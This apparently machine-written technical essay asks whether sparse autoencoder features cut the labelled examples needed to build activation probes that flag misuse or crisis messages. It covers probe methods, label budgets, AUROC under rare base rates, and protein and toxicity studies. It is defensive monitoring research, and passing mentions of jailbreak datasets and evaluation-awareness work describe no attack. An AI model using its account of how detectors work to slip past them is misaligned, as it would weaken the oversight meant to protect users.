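# Do Dictionary Features Reduce the Labelled Data a Detector Needs?

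## Detectors, labels and dictionary features

A detector is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a text) and flags texts in a chosen category, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or messages that suggest a mental-health emergency. Google DeepMind already runs misuse detectors of this kind in user-facing versions of its Gemini model, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them. Detectors are appealing mostly because they are cheap to run. A second language model could screen every message instead, but if it were about as capable as the first, it might double the running cost. A detector adds only the cost of the small classifier, because the model already computes the activations when it answers the user.

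The main difficulty in building a detector is getting the labels. Somebody has to collect examples and mark whether each one belongs to the category. For a rare kind of misuse, there may be only a dozen known cases and few people qualified to judge them. Some researchers expected sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large dictionary of features from unlabelled text, to reduce the number of labels needed. Testing this requires comparing how many labelled examples detectors need with and without these features, and the comparison is easy to get wrong without a precise definition of what counts as a label.

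### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of several thousand numbers called its activation, written $x$ below, with $d$ entries. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines this vector as the sum of the token's input embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all the model's blocks up to and including that layer. Detector builders often take the activation from a layer near the middle of the model, as Kramár and colleagues do.

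A text has many tokens, but a detector needs one score per text. The simplest solution is to use only the last token's activation, which can carry information from all the tokens before it. Other options are averaging the activations over all tokens, max-pooling (taking the largest value of each dimension over all tokens) and attention pooling (combining the tokens using learned weights).

A probe is a simple classifier on activations. Most are linear, with a score

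$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ is a vector of $d$ weights, usually called the probe's direction, and $b$ is a constant. The detector raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold. A probe that takes $x$ itself as input is a raw-activation probe. The two common kinds differ in how they arrive at $w$.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$, and finds the weights that make the known labels most probable. With twenty labelled examples and several thousand weights, in general infinitely many directions separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, and the data give no reason to prefer one. The procedure therefore adds a penalty on the weights. An L2 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j w_j^2$, grows with the square of each weight, so it shrinks large weights strongly but barely affects small ones, which leaves a little weight on almost everything. An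 L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$, grows at the same rate however small the weight already is, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Someone has to choose the strength $\lambda$, normally by comparing how well different values do on labelled examples.

Difference in means skips the search. It takes the average activation of the positive examples and subtracts the average of the negative ones:

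$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, turn this direction into a classifier by taking its dot product with a new activation and passing the result through the same logistic function. This method has no penalty to tune. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that logistic regression optimises classification over all the training examples, while difference in means depends only on the two class averages.

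Difference in means is simple, but it ignores how widely the examples scatter within each class. If the texts vary a great deal in length, for example, and length lies partly along $w$, then length will add noise to every score. A textbook correction multiplies the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which turns the direction away from the noisy dimensions. Marks and Tegmark apply it where the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Under distribution shift, when the messages seen in use differ in kind from the training examples, the noise may lie along other dimensions and the correction can fail to reduce it.

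With few labels there is a more basic difficulty. The matrix $\Sigma$ has a row and a column for each of several thousand dimensions, and a small sample leaves it without an inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. As $\lambda$ grows, the correction fades and the direction returns to the plain difference in means. One can read that method, then, as the choice of somebody who does not trust a small sample to say anything about scatter. It is a common choice in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a study of how models represent the fact that they are under test, uses this kind of construction with very little data: *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction at each layer from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts.

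### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in a language model tend to be hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. The directions then overlap, which does little harm as long as only a few features are present at a time. On this picture an activation is approximately a sum

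$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

in which $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is present, and nearly all the $f_i(x)$ are zero.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such a decomposition. It has two parts, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

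The encoder, on the left, converts an activation into a much longer list of feature values. The decoder, on the right, approximately rebuilds the activation from that list. Training lowers the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping most entries of $f(x)$ at zero. The published designs enforce this sparsity in different ways. Bricken and colleagues use a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and add an L1 penalty on the feature values. TopK SAEs keep the $K$ largest values and set the rest to zero. Lieberum and colleagues use JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature and sets any value below it to zero.

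Training uses no labels, only large numbers of activations on ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, and each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, was trained on activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens.

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the dictionary, and each column is a dictionary feature. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to call the learned unit a "latent", to distinguish it from the concept it may or may not represent. The distinction matters even under the more common name "feature", because the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few features and does not guarantee that a feature will match a category a person would want to flag.

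Two numbers describe an SAE's size. Width is the number of features in the dictionary, and L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Widths in Gemma Scope range from about 16,000 to about a million. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) tabulates SAEs with an L0 of roughly 20, 40, 80 and 640, at widths from 4,096 to 65,536. Some features are active far more often than others. A typical feature is active on very few tokens, but *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies features that are active on at least a tenth of all tokens, and in some cases on half.

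Few people building detectors would need to train their own SAE if they use a model that has a public one. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer collection, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, the value of a single feature is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, set to zero below a threshold. The feature is therefore a linear probe with a built-in threshold, except that its weights were learned without labels. The encoder computes feature values from the activation alone, so they contain no information that the activation lacked. If an SAE reduces the number of labels a detector needs, it must do so by making a good classifier easier to find, for instance because the labels are needed only to choose a few features rather than to fit thousands of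 weights.

### Building an SAE probe

An SAE probe is a simple classifier that takes the values of selected dictionary features as input. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard procedure.

1. Encode the examples. Run the language model on each labelled text, take the activation of the last token, and pass it through the SAE's encoder. The result is a table with one row per text and one column per feature, most of it zeros.
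2. Rank the features. For each feature $i$, compute the absolute difference between its average value on the positive texts and its average value on the negative ones, $|\bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-}|$.
3. Keep the $k$ features with the largest differences. Kantamneni and colleagues use $k = 16$ for probes that a person can read through, and $k = 128$ for performance.
4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those $k$ columns.

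The comparable raw-activation probe is a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on all $d$ entries of the activation.

Steps 2 and 3 are part of the learning, not just preparation for step 4, because the ranking uses the labels. The ranking is difference in means applied to the dictionary features, and a small sample limits it in two ways.

One SAE that Kantamneni and colleagues use has about 131,000 features, with an average of 114 active. Ten labelled texts can then activate at most about 1,140 different features, so more than 99% of the dictionary shows a difference of exactly zero and cannot enter the ranking. If the feature that best matches the category is inactive on the few positive examples, the procedure will not find it.

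The opposite error is selecting an irrelevant feature by luck. A feature that is active on half of all tokens, whatever the text is about, has a one in eight chance of perfectly separating two positives from two negatives, because two of the sixteen equally likely patterns of active and silent do so. Features that common are a small minority, but with only four texts the ranking can't distinguish them from the right one.

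### Counting the labels

A few-shot detector is built from a small number of labelled examples, here from one to about a hundred in total. A zero-label detector is built without labelled examples of the target category, for example by choosing a dictionary feature based on its written description.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, criticised work on prompting for using "few-shot" in several senses. Some researchers trained on a handful of examples but used a large labelled validation set to choose prompts and settings. Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning. They argue that it should not count as few-shot, and that the fair comparison is with ordinary supervised learning on the training and validation examples combined. The term "K-shot" can also mislead readers about how many labels were used. *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*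 (2021) notes that "K-shot" setups commonly take K examples of each class for training and another K of each class for development, so a 16-shot task with two classes uses 64 labels.

The quantity that matters for a detector is its label budget, the number of labelled examples that influenced it in any way. People rarely dispute that training examples count, but they more easily overlook the others.

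If a builder chooses the penalty strength, the layer, the value of $k$, the pooling method or the SAE by comparing results on labelled data, those validation labels belong in the budget. Kantamneni and colleagues count the labels they use to choose the penalty. With three examples or fewer they choose it on the training examples themselves, with 4 to 12 they hold out two at a time, and with 13 to 128 they use six-fold cross-validation, so a probe with a stated sample of $n$ uses $n$ labels in total for training and validation. But they acknowledge that they picked $k$ and the SAEs by looking at test results under normal data conditions, which they describe as a slight leakage of test data. They defend this by saying that they relied on trends over a large number of datasets, much as one might give a future practitioner a rule of thumb. That seems reasonable, though the rule of thumb still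 rests on labels that somebody collected for other categories.

Choosing features can also use labels outside the formal procedure. Suppose a builder finds five features whose descriptions sound right, tests all five on thirty labelled cases and keeps the best. The detector's label budget is then thirty rather than zero, even though it was not trained in the usual sense.

The threshold is probably the easiest one to forget, because many published comparisons never set one. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs on a validation set by minimising a weighted combination of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms from harmless traffic. A direction built from 16 pairs of prompts doesn't come with a threshold. Finding one that keeps false alarms to one in a thousand takes thousands of negative examples, because a thousand would produce only one false alarm on average.

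Labels used only to evaluate a finished detector do not count toward the budget, provided nobody changes the detector after seeing the results.

### AUROC and rare categories

Most comparisons avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. With three positives and four negatives there are twelve pairs, and if nine of them are in the right order, the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1.

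AUROC is a sensible way to compare probes before anyone has chosen a cut-off. But it can mislead badly for rare categories, because it averages over all false-alarm rates, most of which would be intolerable in use. Suppose detector A scores 80% of the positives above every negative and scatters the other 20% at random among the negatives, for an AUROC of 0.90. Detector B scores every positive just below the top 5% of the negatives and above all the others, for an AUROC of 0.95. B has the higher AUROC, but if the operator can accept false alarms on only 1% of harmless messages, A catches about 80% of the positives and B catches none.

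How low the false-alarm rate must be depends on the base rate, the share of all messages that belong to the category. AUROC does not reflect the base rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. At that rate, a million messages contain 100 positives and 999,900 negatives. A detector with a recall of 80% would catch 80 of the 100 positives.

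| False-positive rate | False alarms per million messages | True positives caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 80 | about 0.8% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 80 | about 7% |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really belong to the category. At a false-positive rate of 1%, which would look excellent on a balanced test set, more than 99 flags in 100 are wrong. In general, with recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $\pi$,

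$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The false-positive rate in this example would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one harmless message in 12,500, for half the flags to be correct.

How much low precision matters depends on what happens when a message is flagged. A detector that raises 10,000 false alarms per million messages is a serious nuisance if each flag blocks the user. But if flagged messages only go to a slower, better classifier, the detector has cut that classifier's workload by 99%, which may be enough. Kramár and colleagues describe a system like this with two thresholds. The probe classifies cases with very low or very high scores, and a prompted language model classifies those in between.

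### Four views

Researchers disagree about how to reduce the number of labels a detector needs. Some favour dictionary features, arguing that an SAE has already learned useful features from unlabelled text, so a handful of labelled examples is enough to select the right ones. Sceptics answer that logistic regression or difference in means on the raw activations does about as well with the same labels. Others hope that SAEs can remove the need for labels altogether: if each feature has a written description, a builder can look up the one that matches the category and use it directly as the detector. Still others would rely on language models rather than a different choice of input, because a capable model can classify texts from a prompt or write synthetic positives, and ordinary traffic supplies negatives in any quantity. Some of these approaches can be combined. A builder can train a raw-activation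 probe on synthetic examples, or use described features for some categories and trained probes for the rest. The dispute between dictionary features and raw activations can be tested directly by building both detectors for a given category and label budget and comparing their performance.

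## The view that dictionary features reduce the labels needed

The argument for dictionary features is that training an SAE already does much of the search for a useful direction, so labels are needed only to choose among the features it finds. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels (2024) gave this reasoning in a forum post, *SAE Probing*, before their larger study led them to a more negative view. A token activates about a tenth as many features as its activation has dimensions, so the right combination should be easier to find with little data.

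### The premises

The argument has three premises.

1. The language model represents the category as a direction in its activations.
2. The dictionary isolates that direction in one feature, or in a few.
3. Choosing a few features from a list takes fewer labelled examples than fitting thousands of free weights.

If all three hold, a detector built on dictionary features needs fewer labels than one built on raw activations.

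Dictionary features and linear probes on raw activations both depend on the idea that models represent concepts as directions, so the idea doesn't favour either method. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which presents a public collection of SAEs for the Qwen models, describes the idea as a hypothesis about high-level concepts, skills and behaviours.

This view depends mostly on the claim that the dictionary isolates the concept. The sparsity constraint discourages an SAE from activating many features, so if a concept turns up often in the training text, the SAE does better to represent it with one dedicated feature than with a combination of five. The Qwen Team describe SAE features as a "candidate vocabulary" for what a model's internal state contains, and "candidate" seems the right word. A dedicated feature for a category that appears in one message in ten thousand would help the SAE very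 little, so it may not learn one, and labels are often scarce for such categories.

Kantamneni and colleagues call the hoped-for benefit an inductive bias, which means a built-in preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. This preference matters most when the data leave many solutions open. But in the forum post, Kantamneni and Engels point out that the SAE loses information when it replaces an activation of about 3,500 dimensions with roughly a hundred active features. The argument can therefore be tested: the SAE probe should have an advantage when labels are few, and that advantage should shrink or reverse as labels accumulate. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a dictionary of the model's "true" features might give only a mild advantage.

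### How many labels the search takes

The claim about choosing and fitting has a simple justification from counting. Suppose that $k$ of the $W$ features in the dictionary matter and the others are irrelevant. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so telling all the possible sets of $k$ features apart takes at least

$$\log_2 \binom{W}{k} \approx k \log_2 \frac{W}{k}$$

labels. An unregularised linear fit on raw activations needs a number of labels on the order of $d$, the number of dimensions. With $d$ labelled texts or fewer, some direction will in general fit even randomly assigned labels, so a perfect fit says nothing about new texts.

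For an SAE with 131,072 ($2^{17}$) features, the formula gives 17 labels for finding one relevant feature, about 208 for a set of 16 and about 1,280 for a set of 128. The comparable figure for raw activations in Gemma 2 9B is about 3,500. Noise and constant factors change all of these numbers, so only their relative size means much. The advantage over raw activations is a factor of about 200 if a single feature matches the category, and less than 3 if the detector needs 128 of them.

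Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved a well-known version of this comparison for logistic regression. According to *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023), the number of examples needed with an L1 penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. For any rotationally invariant method, the number of examples needed grows at least linearly in the worst case. A method is rotationally invariant if rotating all the activations in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty is rotationally invariant because the penalty depends only on the length of $w$, whereas an L1 penalty depends on the choice of axes.

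The argument depends on an SAE as well as an L1 penalty because the individual dimensions of an activation are unlikely to be special, as Kantamneni and colleagues note. With raw activations, an L1 penalty would push weights to zero along axes that have no particular meaning. The SAE's dictionary provides axes on which a solution with few non-zero weights is at least plausible.

Theorists have since strengthened the case for sparse methods when there are fewer examples than dimensions. According to *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026), Matsumoto and Mazumdar (2025) proposed an algorithm that repeatedly sets all but the largest weights to zero and needs only the optimal number of examples for sparse binary problems of this kind.

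This argument assumes that only a few features matter. If a category depends a little on each of a thousand features, the formula gives about 7,000 labels, twice as many as for the raw activations. The guarantees also require that the relevant features are not near copies of irrelevant ones, because two features that fire on the same texts are indistinguishable in any sample.

The figure of 3,500 is also too high for raw activations. Nobody with twenty labels would use an unregularised fit. With an L2 penalty or difference in means, the number of labels needed depends mainly on how far apart the two classes are relative to their scatter, and it can be far smaller than $d$. Ng's linear growth describes the worst case, and real activations may need far fewer labels.

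### Finding one feature among 131,072

A worked example shows how quickly a few labels can narrow the list. Take 131,072 independent features, each of which fires on 10% of texts whatever they are about. An irrelevant feature separates the sample by luck if it fires on all $a$ positives and on none of the $b$ negatives. The expected number of such features is

$$W \times 0.1^a \times 0.9^b.$$

| Positives and negatives (of each) | Expected number of lucky features |
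|---|---|
| 2 | 1,062 |
| 3 | 96 |
| 4 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.0006 |

With four labelled examples of each class, eight or nine wrong features fit the labels as well as the right one. With five of each, the chance that at least one wrong feature fits equally well is still slightly more than a half. With eight of each, that chance falls to about one in 1,800, so sixteen labels are enough to find the right feature among 131,072.

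The positives account for nearly all of the reduction in the expected number. One more positive cuts it by a factor of ten, as much as about 22 more negatives would. But negatives are often easy to get, and two positives with 69 ordinary texts as negatives would also bring the expected number below one.

Features that fire more often are harder to eliminate. If every feature fired on half of all texts, each label, positive or negative, would halve the expected number of remaining candidates. It would then take 17 labels to reduce that number to one, matching the 17 bits counted above.

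The example optimistically assumes that the right feature never makes a mistake. A feature that fires on 80% of positives has only a 17% chance of firing on all eight, so a builder who required perfect separation would usually discard it. Allowing two misses in eight raises its chance of passing to about 80% (if it never fires on the negatives), but also lets an average of 1.3 wrong features pass by chance. With twelve positives, twelve negatives and three misses allowed, the right feature passes about as often, and the expected number of wrong features that pass falls to 0.006. An imperfect feature therefore raises the number of labels needed from sixteen to about twenty-four, which is still small.

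### Features that follow the topic

The more serious problem is that features may not be independent of the category. Suppose a builder wants to detect requests for help with making a toxin and takes the negatives from ordinary traffic. Features for chemistry, laboratory equipment and step-by-step instructions will fire on most of the positives and few of the negatives. They separate the sample mainly because they are correlated with the category, rather than by chance.

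Suppose there are a hundred such features, and each fires on 90% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. The probability that one of them survives eight examples of each kind, by firing on every positive and no negative, is $0.9^8 \times 0.8^8$, or about 7%. About seven of the hundred would survive, compared with an expected 0.0006 features that survive by luck. With sixteen examples of each kind, the expected number of survivors among the hundred is still 0.5.

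More labels may never rule out a feature that tracks an accident of data collection. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often, so ten thousand more examples from it would not have shown that the feature was wrong.

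Better negatives help much more than additional ones of the same kind. If the negatives are harmless chemistry questions, the chemistry feature also fires on 90% of them, and its chance of surviving eight positives and eight negatives falls to about four in a billion. Someone has to think of the confounder first, and a raw-activation probe would benefit from the same negatives. Dictionary features have one advantage here, which is that a builder can read the descriptions of the surviving features and remove the one about chemistry, whereas a raw direction has no description.

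### Predicting protein function from 24 sequences

Some of the most favourable evidence on very small samples comes from biology, where every label is a laboratory measurement. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) predicted how well mutated proteins work, such as how brightly a variant of green fluorescent protein glows. They used ESM2, a language model for protein sequences in which each token is an amino acid.

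They used six datasets of measurements covering five proteins. For each dataset, they fine-tuned ESM2 on related sequences and trained a separate SAE with 4,096 features on the activations of layer 24. Neither step used the measurements. They then averaged each feature over the sequence and fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with an L2 penalty, on 8, 24, 96 or 384 measured sequences. These totals include the sequences they held out to choose the penalty, so choosing it required no extra labels.

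Tsui and colleagues ran the same regression on two baselines, the layer-24 activations themselves and the model's logits (its output scores for each amino acid). They repeated every test nine times and measured the rank correlation between predicted and measured function, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. Averaged over the six datasets, their results for randomly sampled test sequences were as follows.

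| Labelled sequences | SAE features | Layer-24 activations | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.287 | 0.265 | 0.188 |
| 24 | 0.417 | 0.387 | 0.310 |
| 96 | 0.585 | 0.553 | 0.442 |
| 384 | 0.668 | 0.662 | 0.547 |

The results are roughly what the argument predicts. The SAE features do better than the activations at every sample size, but their lead is never large and has almost gone at 384 sequences. A probe on activations would need about 31 sequences to match the SAE probe's result with 24, interpolating between the activation results at 24 and 96. That saving is useful if each measurement is hard to obtain, but it is far less than the factor of 200 from the counting argument.

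The lead is also uneven across datasets. Two thirds of the gap at 24 sequences comes from the fluorescent protein, where the SAE probe reached 0.38, the activations 0.26 and the logits 0.43. With 24 sequences, the standard deviation across the nine repetitions was between 0.05 and 0.14 for the SAE probes, which is larger than most of the differences between methods.

Tsui and colleagues report that the features outperformed the baselines in 67% of the random-sample comparisons. At two decimal places, the features beat both baselines in 13 of the 24 comparisons and tied with the better one in three, so the 67% seems to count ties as wins. Across all their tests, the figure is 58%. Some of these tests were harder because the test sequences had mutations at positions absent from the training data, or more mutations per sequence, and the features led in 69% of those cases. In the hardest test,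 they trained only on variants that work less well than the natural protein and tested on variants that work better. All the methods did poorly, which Tsui and colleagues attribute to ESM2, because an SAE can only reorganise information already in the underlying model.

They attribute the advantage to the SAE concentrating the relevant information in a few features. In the SAE probes, the top 5% of the weights accounted for about 38% of the variance among the weights, compared with about 28% in the probes on activations. This concentration is modest, because the top 5% is still about 200 of the 4,096 features, and more than half of the variance lies outside them.

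It is unclear how much of this carries over to detectors. The task was to rank variants of one protein on a continuous scale, whereas a detector has to find rare positives in varied traffic. Each SAE was also trained on sequences related to the protein, and Tsui and colleagues found that performance depended strongly on how many of these sequences they had. The closest equivalent for a misuse detector would be an SAE trained on conversations about, say, chemistry, rather than a public SAE trained on general text.

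A direct test on text would give every method the same few labelled examples and plot performance against the number of examples. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses this kind of design, with 1 to 256 labelled documents per class and five random samples at each size. However, it plots differences between SAE designs, which do not show whether features beat raw activations.

### Toxicity, jailbreaks and transfer between languages

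Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for text classification in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used the Gemma 2 models and their public SAEs on tasks that included jailbreak attempts, harmful prompts and toxicity in several languages. For each text, they summed each feature's values over all the tokens, then set the feature to 1 if its total exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. They trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on all the resulting binary features.

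As baselines, they used a raw-activation probe on the last token and TF-IDF, an older method that uses no language model and weights the words in a text by how distinctive they are. They scored each method by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages across classes.

Gallifant and colleagues tested multilingual toxicity detection with between 5% and 100% of the training set. The binarised features scored 0.85 to 0.90, and the raw-activation probe scored 0.80 to 0.85. The researchers conclude that their method is robust even when data are scarce.

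These fractions do not show how many labels the probes used. If a language has 5,000 training texts, 5% of them is 250 labels, well above the few-shot range. If features help by shortening the search, their lead should grow as the number of labels falls. The two ranges lie 0.05 apart at both ends, which looks more like an input that is somewhat better at every sample size. Such an input would still let a builder reach a given F1 with fewer labels, but not because it shortens the search.

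The more detailed toxicity results in the appendix are much closer. Gallifant and colleagues list twelve comparisons between SAE features and raw activations, across three layers, two versions of the 9-billion-parameter model, and original or translated text. The features scored higher in seven, the activations in four, and one was a tie. Both averaged 0.769. At the middle layer of the base model, with texts in their original languages, the features scored 0.794 and the activations 0.792.

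Transfer between languages can also save labels, since a builder with English examples might not need any in Spanish. When Gallifant and colleagues trained on English features and tested on Spanish, Russian and German, F1 was 15–20% lower than when they trained on the language itself. That may be acceptable when the alternative is no detector at all. But the twenty most important features were mostly different in each language, and the overlap between pairs of languages was often only 0.06 to 0.26 on a scale where 1 means identical. So the dictionary does not seem to hold one toxicity feature that works in every language, as the simplest version of the argument would suggest.

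Kantamneni and colleagues object that Gallifant and colleagues compared their method only with single-token baselines. The SAE probe received features from every token in the text, but the raw-activation probe received only the last token's activations. If a message contains a slur in the middle, the slur's features count directly towards the SAE probe's score, but the slur affects the raw-activation probe only if the model has carried information about it forward to the last token. The other baseline, TF-IDF, used every word but no activations. Only the SAE probe therefore had both the model's activations and the whole text.

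The objection leaves the cause of the gain uncertain, though the features may still have contributed. Pooling raises a similar question about Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers. The protein study avoids this problem because Tsui and colleagues averaged the features and the activations over the sequence in the same way.

The gains in both studies came from fitting a detector to the complete list of features with an L2 penalty, whereas the argument relies on selecting features. Ng's logarithmic saving does not apply to L2 penalties. Gallifant and colleagues also tried selecting features by difference in means. The selected features scored 0.75 to 0.80 in the test with reduced data, below the raw activations, but they scored better on average when the training and test languages differed.

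Dictionary features could also reduce the labels needed by changing how a probe compares texts. With an L2 penalty, the direction a probe learns is a weighted sum of its training examples, so the probe in effect scores a new text by its similarity to each of them. For binarised features, this similarity is the number of features two texts share, whereas for raw activations it is a dot product, which a few large components common to all texts can dominate. Twenty examples might therefore train a better probe on dictionary features than on raw activations, even if no single feature matches the category. Neither study tests this explanation, and if it is correct, better scaling of the raw activations might achieve much the same.

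## The view that a simple probe on raw activations is enough

Sceptics of dictionary features argue that a penalised logistic regression, or a difference in means, can find a good direction from a few dozen labelled examples if the model separates the category clearly. Using an SAE would then save few labels.

### Why thousands of weights don't need thousands of labels

Logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution when some direction separates the labelled examples perfectly. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAPTOR* that this is because scaling up the weights keeps lowering the loss. An L2 penalty gives a single solution, which is a weighted sum of the training activations. With 16 labelled texts, fitting the probe therefore means choosing 16 coefficients, however many dimensions the activation has.

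The penalty strength $\lambda$ determines which sum results. When $\lambda$ is very large, the weights stay close to zero, the probe gives every text almost the same probability, and the direction it learns is the difference in means. When $\lambda$ is very small and the classes are separable, the direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the nearest positives and negatives. Textbook bounds for wide-gap classifiers depend on the ratio of the data's spread to the gap's width, not on the number of dimensions.

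In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) used public safety datasets to train a probe on activations from every layer of Qwen2.5-7B, giving it 100,352 weights. With 32 labels, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on 7 of the 14 datasets they compared in detail. The tasks were not hard, since a classifier based only on which words a text contains scored at least 0.70 on all 14. But the results show that a probe can work with about 3,000 times as many weights as labels.

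### When difference in means is the best rule

Suppose the activations of the positives and negatives are normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and only their centres, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, differ. The relative probability of the two classes at a point $x$ then depends only on $(\mu^+ - \mu^-)\cdot x$. If the centres are known exactly, no classifier can beat difference in means.

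Real activations are not spherical, but treating them as if they were may still be sensible when there are very few labels. Difference in means estimates only two averages, so it has little room to overfit. This simplicity becomes a disadvantage as the number of labels grows. For example, if the class means differ by 3 units in each of two dimensions, and the standard deviation within each class is 1 in the first dimension and 5 in the second, difference in means weights the two dimensions equally and reaches an AUROC of only 0.80, even with unlimited labels. Logistic regression gives the noisier dimension much less weight and approaches 0.98.

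*An empirical study of pretrained representations for few-shot classification* (2019), which covers image models, also predicts that logistic regression will set the upper bound on performance when there are many examples.

Evidence from both small and large labelled datasets fits this pattern. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, report that several common classifiers learning new image categories from a few examples do no better than assigning each image to the nearer class average. Gao and colleagues used about 80% of each of six text datasets to build probes on six language models. Logistic regression with a tuned penalty averaged 86.6% accuracy at the best layer, about four points more than difference in means. The gap was under two points on Cities, where both methods scored close to 100%, and between about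 four and eight points on sarcasm. These results suggest a crossover but do not show how many labels are needed to reach it on language-model activations.

In principle, a tuned logistic regression should never be much worse than difference in means, because a heavy penalty reproduces it. But it is hard to choose the penalty from a handful of labels. Gao and colleagues found that, even with full datasets, logistic regression was about three points less accurate with a preset penalty than with a tuned one.

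Rigidity can also help when the test data differ from the training data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares the two methods on medical questions written in several styles. The methods scored about the same in every style but one, where difference in means scored an average of 0.070 AUROC higher across four models.

### A worked example

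The two round clouds make it possible to calculate how well difference in means does with $n$ labels, half of them positive. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the true centres. Each class average comes from $n/2$ examples, so the difference between the two averages has an error of variance $4\sigma^2/n$ in every dimension. Over $d$ dimensions these errors add up to a random vector of length about $\sqrt{4\sigma^2 d/n}$, almost at right angles to the true direction. The cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the true one is therefore about

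$$c = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4\sigma^2 d/n}}.$$

Along the learned direction, the class centres are $\delta c$ apart, and each class still has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta c}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an activation with 3,584 dimensions, the width of Qwen2.5-7B, this gives the following values.

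| Separation $\delta$ | 16 labels | 64 labels | 256 labels | 1,024 labels | True direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\sigma$ | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| $4\sigma$ | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| $6\sigma$ | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.996 | >0.999 | >0.999 |
| $10\sigma$ | 0.99 | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 |

A probe can be a good detector even when its direction is mostly noise. With 16 labels and a separation of $10\sigma$, the cosine between the learned and true directions is only 0.32, which is an angle of more than 70 degrees. The AUROC is still 0.99, because about a third of the separation remains along the learned direction, and that is enough to distinguish the classes.

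Dictionary features can add almost nothing in that case. They could help at $4\sigma$, where the 16-label probe scores 0.65 and a feature matching the true direction would score 0.998. The number of labels a dictionary could save therefore depends on how clearly the model already separates the category. A comparison on well-separated categories should find no difference between the methods.

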